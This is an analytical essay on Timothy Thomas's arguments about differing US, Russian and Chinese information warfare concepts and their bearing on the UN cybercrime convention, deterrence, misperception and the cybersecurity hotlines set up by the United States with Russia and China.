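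### The cybercrime convention

Negotiations on cybercrime are a better test of whether vocabulary was the obstacle to agreement, because they produced a treaty. Russia proposed this UN convention as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which Russia had helped prepare but never signed. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention in December 2024.

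The treaty's name was a problem from the start. A Russian draft of 2016 used "cybercrime", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (August 2026), but the next version used "information crime". The General Assembly's 2019 resolution referred to the use of technology "for criminal purposes". Seger reports that Russia objected to "cybercrime" during the negotiations. The delegates compromised by putting both "cybercrime" and a long phrase about information and communications technology in the title.

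They could not compromise as easily on content. Russia wanted to include offenses such as extremism and incitement to subversive activities, and China, Iran and India also wanted to punish certain kinds of speech, according to an article in Just Security. A coalition of mostly democratic states refused. The final text largely follows the Budapest Convention and covers far fewer crimes than Russia wanted.

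Ninety-six countries have signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, but only three have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States has not signed. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the convention's meetings (Anjum and Abdalla 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

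The argument over content will resume soon. Russia and Egypt have proposed more offenses for a supplementary protocol to the convention against cybercrime, and a Russian foreign ministry official expects talks to begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026).

### Do terms or interests divide the states?

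Pavlova and colleagues argue that Russia's UN proposals serve to restrain online content and give governments control of the Internet. If they are right, a shared vocabulary would do little to resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what governments should be allowed to do. They oppose the Russian position, and their co-author Painter was formerly the senior US cyber diplomat, but Russian documents support their claim about content. The Russian Federation's *Concept of UN Convention on International Information Security* lists among the threats uses of technology that harm the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment of States".

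The dispute covers both speech and states' responsibility for proxies operating from their territory. China has called Russia's concept a "good foundation" for new law, but it had a paragraph on that responsibility removed from the second working group's final report. Agreeing on definitions would not have made China more willing to accept the obligation.

Thomas underestimated the problem by treating it too much as a matter of labels when he wrote that the United States dealt with the mind under other terms, such as human rights. Rewording cannot reconcile the US and Russian positions, because free-speech rights limit what a government may do about its citizens' opinions, while the Russian doctrine gives the government a duty to protect its citizens from harmful influence.

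In *Divided by a common language*, Giles and Hagestad (2013) compared Chinese, Russian and English cyber definitions and argued that talks would be extremely difficult without agreed definitions "and even concepts". Concepts matter because two governments can translate "information security" correctly and still mean different things by it.

A glossary project made some progress on this. Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011) reported that the EastWest Institute, a think tank, and Moscow State University's Information Security Institute had brought American and Russian experts together to define 20 terms, including cyberspace. Earlier attempts had stalled for over a decade on "cybersecurity" because the Russians would not separate it from information security. The experts solved this by treating "cyber" as a subset of "information", according to the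 EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*.

That solution let them discuss networks, which both countries wanted to protect, without first settling what to do about content. It did not bind either government, and there is no evidence that it changed a UN vote. Clearer terms might matter more to other countries, most of which supported both the Russian and the French resolutions on the permanent body even though the two partly contradicted each other. The experts put off defining the harder terms. The EastWest Institute's *Cyberspace Cooperation* lists "information security" and "information aggression" among those they planned to define next.

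## Why did Thomas think the differences mattered for deterrence and misperception?

Thomas feared that unfamiliar foreign concepts would make a commander more likely to misjudge whether an attack had begun when he had to decide quickly, for example after his radar screens went blank. Chapter five of the Foreign Military Studies Office book has much more on such misperception than on deterrence. It predicts that success in information warfare could give China a "strategic deterrent role" in the Asia-Pacific, but it does not explain how any state would deter an electronic attack, which Thomas discussed mostly in other texts.

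### The argument in chapter five

Thomas's argument starts with the difficulty of judging an adversary's intent. Tanks moving toward a border give a fair idea of what an army plans, but he thought it "much more difficult to measure the intent of an electron". A program hidden in a power company's computers could be meant to steal documents or to cut off the electricity later, and the defender may be unable to tell which.

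Attackers can also disguise the source of an electronic attack, and the victim may not notice the attack at once. Everyone would immediately recognize a nuclear detonation, Thomas writes, whereas an electronic attack on a nuclear power station "may only initially produce darkness". Power failures usually have innocent causes, so the operators could take hours to suspect an attack.

Two countries with identical manuals would still face both difficulties, because neither comes from national concepts. Thomas draws on foreign thinking only when he discusses Chinese deception and how Americans look for their own weaknesses.

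Thomas concluded from Chinese publications that China's leaders might use information warfare to fight a war, to win without one, or to promote stability through new military theories. He expected Westerners to keep guessing whether the PLA was "appearing weak when strong" or the reverse. The Chinese exercises he had read about were hard to interpret. In nearly all of them, a "blue" force with superior technology made a "red" force rely on backup systems or countertactics. Thomas thought this might mean that the PLA expected to absorb a first strike. But the PLA might also have been rehearsing against the strongest opponent it could imagine, as armies often do. General Dai was also arguing for active offense at the time.

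Thomas thought the worst mistake Americans could make was to look for their vulnerabilities using only American methods. He called the US approach empirical and recommended also trying the dialectic, which looks for opposed forces in a situation. Dai, for example, saw the main contradiction in combat as the one between starting and stopping the flow of information. An opponent who thinks this way might look for the moment when a force most depends on its data, rather than for the computer that is easiest to break into. The advice is sensible, but Thomas gives no example of an American weakness that dialectical analysis had found and empirical analysis had missed.

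In chapter eleven, first published as an article in 1999, Thomas adds time pressure to his argument. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after picking it up on radar. According to Thomas, the ship's Aegis system had indicated an F-14 fighter. He calls the danger "perception-reaction", meaning that operators act on what a screen shows before anyone can check it. An enemy might exploit this by planting false radar images so convincing that a country fired its precision missiles at nothing and then readied its nuclear forces. The *Vincennes* case supports his point about haste but not the one about differing concepts, because the Americans misidentified a real aircraft without being misled by any foreign doctrine.

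### One intrusion under three usages

The clearest example of terms that could mislead comes from January 2001, when a Chinese specialist told Thomas that information warfare "occurs all the time, in peace and war", as part of the ideological struggle, while an information operation (IO) "only occurs in wartime". US doctrine of 1998 was nearly the opposite, confining information warfare but not IO to crisis or conflict.

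Suppose that in peacetime a Chinese military unit enters an American port's network, copies the port's plans for loading military cargo and installs a hidden program that lets it return. Under the 1998 US definitions, this cannot be information warfare because there is no crisis. It could be an information operation if the hidden program counts as affecting the port's systems, though many Americans would call it espionage. In the Chinese specialist's usage, it is information warfare and cannot be an information operation.

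Suppose American intelligence obtains a Chinese report describing the intrusion as "information warfare". An analyst who read the phrase in its American sense would conclude that Beijing believed a crisis had begun, and might advise a higher alert. If Washington complained, a Chinese official could reply that China had conducted no information operations against the United States. This would be true in the Chinese sense of the term, but the Americans would think he was lying. Conversely, if the Chinese specialist saw an American document that called a peacetime intrusion into a Chinese port an "information operation", he might infer that the United States already considered itself at war.

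Captain Bikkenin's definition of an information weapon includes stealing information after penetrating a security system, so a Russian who used it would say that the unit had used a weapon against the port. An American might then think that Moscow was calling the theft an armed attack.

A careful analyst would look beyond one word and check whether ships had left harbor or troops had moved. The evidence for the Chinese usage comes mainly from one unnamed person, although Dai's published definition, which refers to a battlefield, is compatible with it. Such misreading is most likely when words are the main evidence, as in an official statement or a stolen document.

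### What would deter an information attack?

Thomas was interested in deterrence before he compared the three countries. Thomas (1996) called the subject "a new strategic challenge" in *Deterring Information Warfare*, published in the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*. The 2005 book returns to it in two places.

In chapter four, Thomas suggests that international law might deter attacks on the mind by warning of the consequences. He includes both persuasion and devices that might disrupt the brain itself. But a warning deters only if someone is likely to carry it out, and Thomas does not say who would. A law would also have to separate attacks from ordinary persuasion, which is difficult if, as he writes, advertisers and the mass media conduct information operations against the brain every day.

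Chapter eleven describes the problem of "information-based intent". A defender who wants to retaliate must find out where a stream of electrons originated, who sent it and what it was meant to do, even though the sender may have routed it through several countries. The apparent culprit may be an innocent person whose computer someone else used. The defender must also decide how much retaliation is enough. Thomas notes that a soldier under fire from a tank has a simpler choice, to hide or shoot back.

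Other American writers had reached similar conclusions without comparing national concepts. Harknett's *Information Warfare and Deterrence* (*Parameters*, autumn 1996) treats deterrence as persuading a challenger that an attack will do him more harm than good. Each side therefore needs to know the other's aims, commitment and resources. The challenger must also believe that he cannot escape or reduce the punishment. Nuclear retaliation meets this condition because its effects are so reliable, but threats to disrupt the challenger's networks do not, because he can build backups, repair the damage or attack the defender's networks first.

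Harknett saw further drawbacks to retaliating in kind. The attacker may depend much less on networks than the victim does. He cited a RAND survey that rated countries' e-mail connections in 1995 from 0 to 16, with much of Africa at 0 and most of the Middle East and Southeast Asia no higher than 4. Damage to shared networks may also spread back to the country that retaliates. Worst of all, the attacker may be a small group that nobody can identify. Harknett concluded that governments should build strong offenses and defenses and treat any deterrence as a by-product.

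A workshop at the National Defense University was more hopeful. Hayes and Wheatley (1996) report in their summary, *Information Warfare and Deterrence*, the workshop's view that existing US policy already deterred many information attacks because the United States stood ready to answer any attack with all appropriate means. They also warn that deterrence applies only under quite restrictive assumptions.

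Their book on the workshop, also called *Information Warfare and Deterrence*, says that deterrence requires certainty of punishment. An attacker can avoid punishment by staying anonymous or by making the damage look like a design flaw. The book cites tests in which defenders detected about 5 percent of attacks on computer systems and reported 5 percent of those, so the authorities would hear of only one attack in 400. If those figures were even roughly right, few attackers had much reason to fear retaliation.

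### Would shared terms reduce the danger?

Those obstacles would remain even if Washington, Moscow and Beijing defined information warfare the same way. A shared definition wouldn't help anyone trace an intruder through three countries or detect the other 95 percent of attacks. Thomas himself said attacks were hard to attribute because attackers disguise and reroute them.

A government's concepts determine what it counts as an attack, and therefore what it will retaliate for. Seventy percent of the workshop's participants wanted the United States to declare a policy on information attacks, and the group preferred to define it by effects, promising a response to attacks "by whatever means". This partly avoided the problem of terms, because such a policy needs no agreed meaning of "information warfare". It works well for a wrecked telephone exchange, but much less well for a hostile television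 campaign, which the workshop also discussed and which some participants doubted would have much effect. Russian theorists had a category for such a campaign, information-psychological conflict. A government that broadcasts into Russia without knowing this could accidentally do something Russia regards as an attack, and Harknett's requirement that each side understand the other would not be met.

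In his strongest example, Thomas cites a 1998 *Boston Globe* report and writes in chapter eleven that Russian military doctrine anticipated a virus or electromagnetic attack on military information systems, followed by a nuclear strike on Moscow. If so, a computer failure that an American officer would treat as a fault might look to a Russian officer like the start of a nuclear war. The example supports Thomas's case for reading foreign theory better than it supports his hopes for agreed terms, because a study of Russian doctrine might reveal this difference in expectations, while a glossary would not.

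The nuclear danger was still a concern in 2023, when NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* warned that cyber threats to nuclear systems make nuclear use more likely through false warning or miscalculation, and that technical security measures alone cannot give enough confidence in those systems. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Technical Means Strategic Ends* is closer to Thomas's view. It argues that states use cyber operations to pursue information warfare aims drawn from their own doctrines, and that this complicates deterrence. However, it cites Thomas's later work on Russia, so it does not independently confirm his view.

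### The hotline Thomas wanted

As a practical remedy, Thomas proposed an information warfare hotline between governments, located with the existing nuclear hotline, so that leaders could ask what had happened before they responded. He modeled it on the link that the United States and Russia set up for Y2K, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. He writes that the two countries agreed to place experts in each other's nuclear command centers so that neither would mistake a blank screen for an attack.

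Y2K was an easy case because both governments knew the date, feared the same accident, and had nothing to gain by hiding the cause. A deliberate attack would be harder to handle because the other government may be the attacker.

The United States and Russia built something close to his proposal. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links that the two countries announced in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malicious software. Officials could make formal inquiries about serious incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two sides had established in 1987 and staffed around the clock. The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would also have a secure voice line, built into the leaders' existing hotline.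 The stated purpose of the links was to prevent misperception and escalation, as Thomas had wanted, though nothing in the announcement suggests the idea came from him.

In chapter eleven, Thomas said a hotline would first require work to agree on terminology, concepts and theory. The two governments exchanged white papers and unclassified military strategies, but the White House announcement mentions no agreed definitions. The *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) refers to threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies, a phrase broad enough to cover both countries' concerns. A working group on these threats first met that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. Thomas seems to have overestimated how much agreement on theory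 a hotline needed.

The first reported use of the US-Russian cybersecurity link came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia against interfering in the US presidential election. NBC Philadelphia reported that the message said international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied in cyberspace. The press called the channel the "Red Phone", but the specialist blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) explains that the message went by e-mail through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, not over the leaders' hotline. The post also cites an intelligence official who called the message "muddled" because it set no clear line and threatened no specific consequence, faults that made it a weak deterrent by Harknett's standards.

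The fullest account comes from the US Senate's intelligence committee (SSCI), which had copies of the correspondence. Each government sent four messages, and only three of the eight were substantive. The Americans mentioned the scanning of state election systems and later sent more technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said that some of the same activity had also hit Russia. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, saw using the link as a response to frequent Russian complaints that Washington was not using the standard official channels, and not as an escalation.

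Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov played the episode down, speaking of "an ordinary closed line" for conversations between heads of state. VOA's *Kremlin*, which reported the remark, rated it false because the system was for crises. Peskov was also describing a telephone line, but the message had gone by e-mail.

Russian officials later insisted they had cooperated. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that one official said Moscow had given "exhaustive answers" and Washington had not followed up on them. In December 2018 the deputy head of Russia's national center for computer incidents offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed, according to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*.

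The link carried messages as its designers intended, but it did not settle who was responsible. The United States had already publicly accused Russia on 7 October, and Russia denied it. A hotline can help an innocent government clear itself, or help two governments recognize an accident or a third party's attack, but it cannot make a government admit to something it wants to hide, however well both sides understand each other's terms.

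The United States and China agreed on a narrower hotline in September 2015, as part of a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. It was for problems that arose when one government answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Because it connected law enforcement officials, it would be of little use to a military commander whose radar screen had gone blank.
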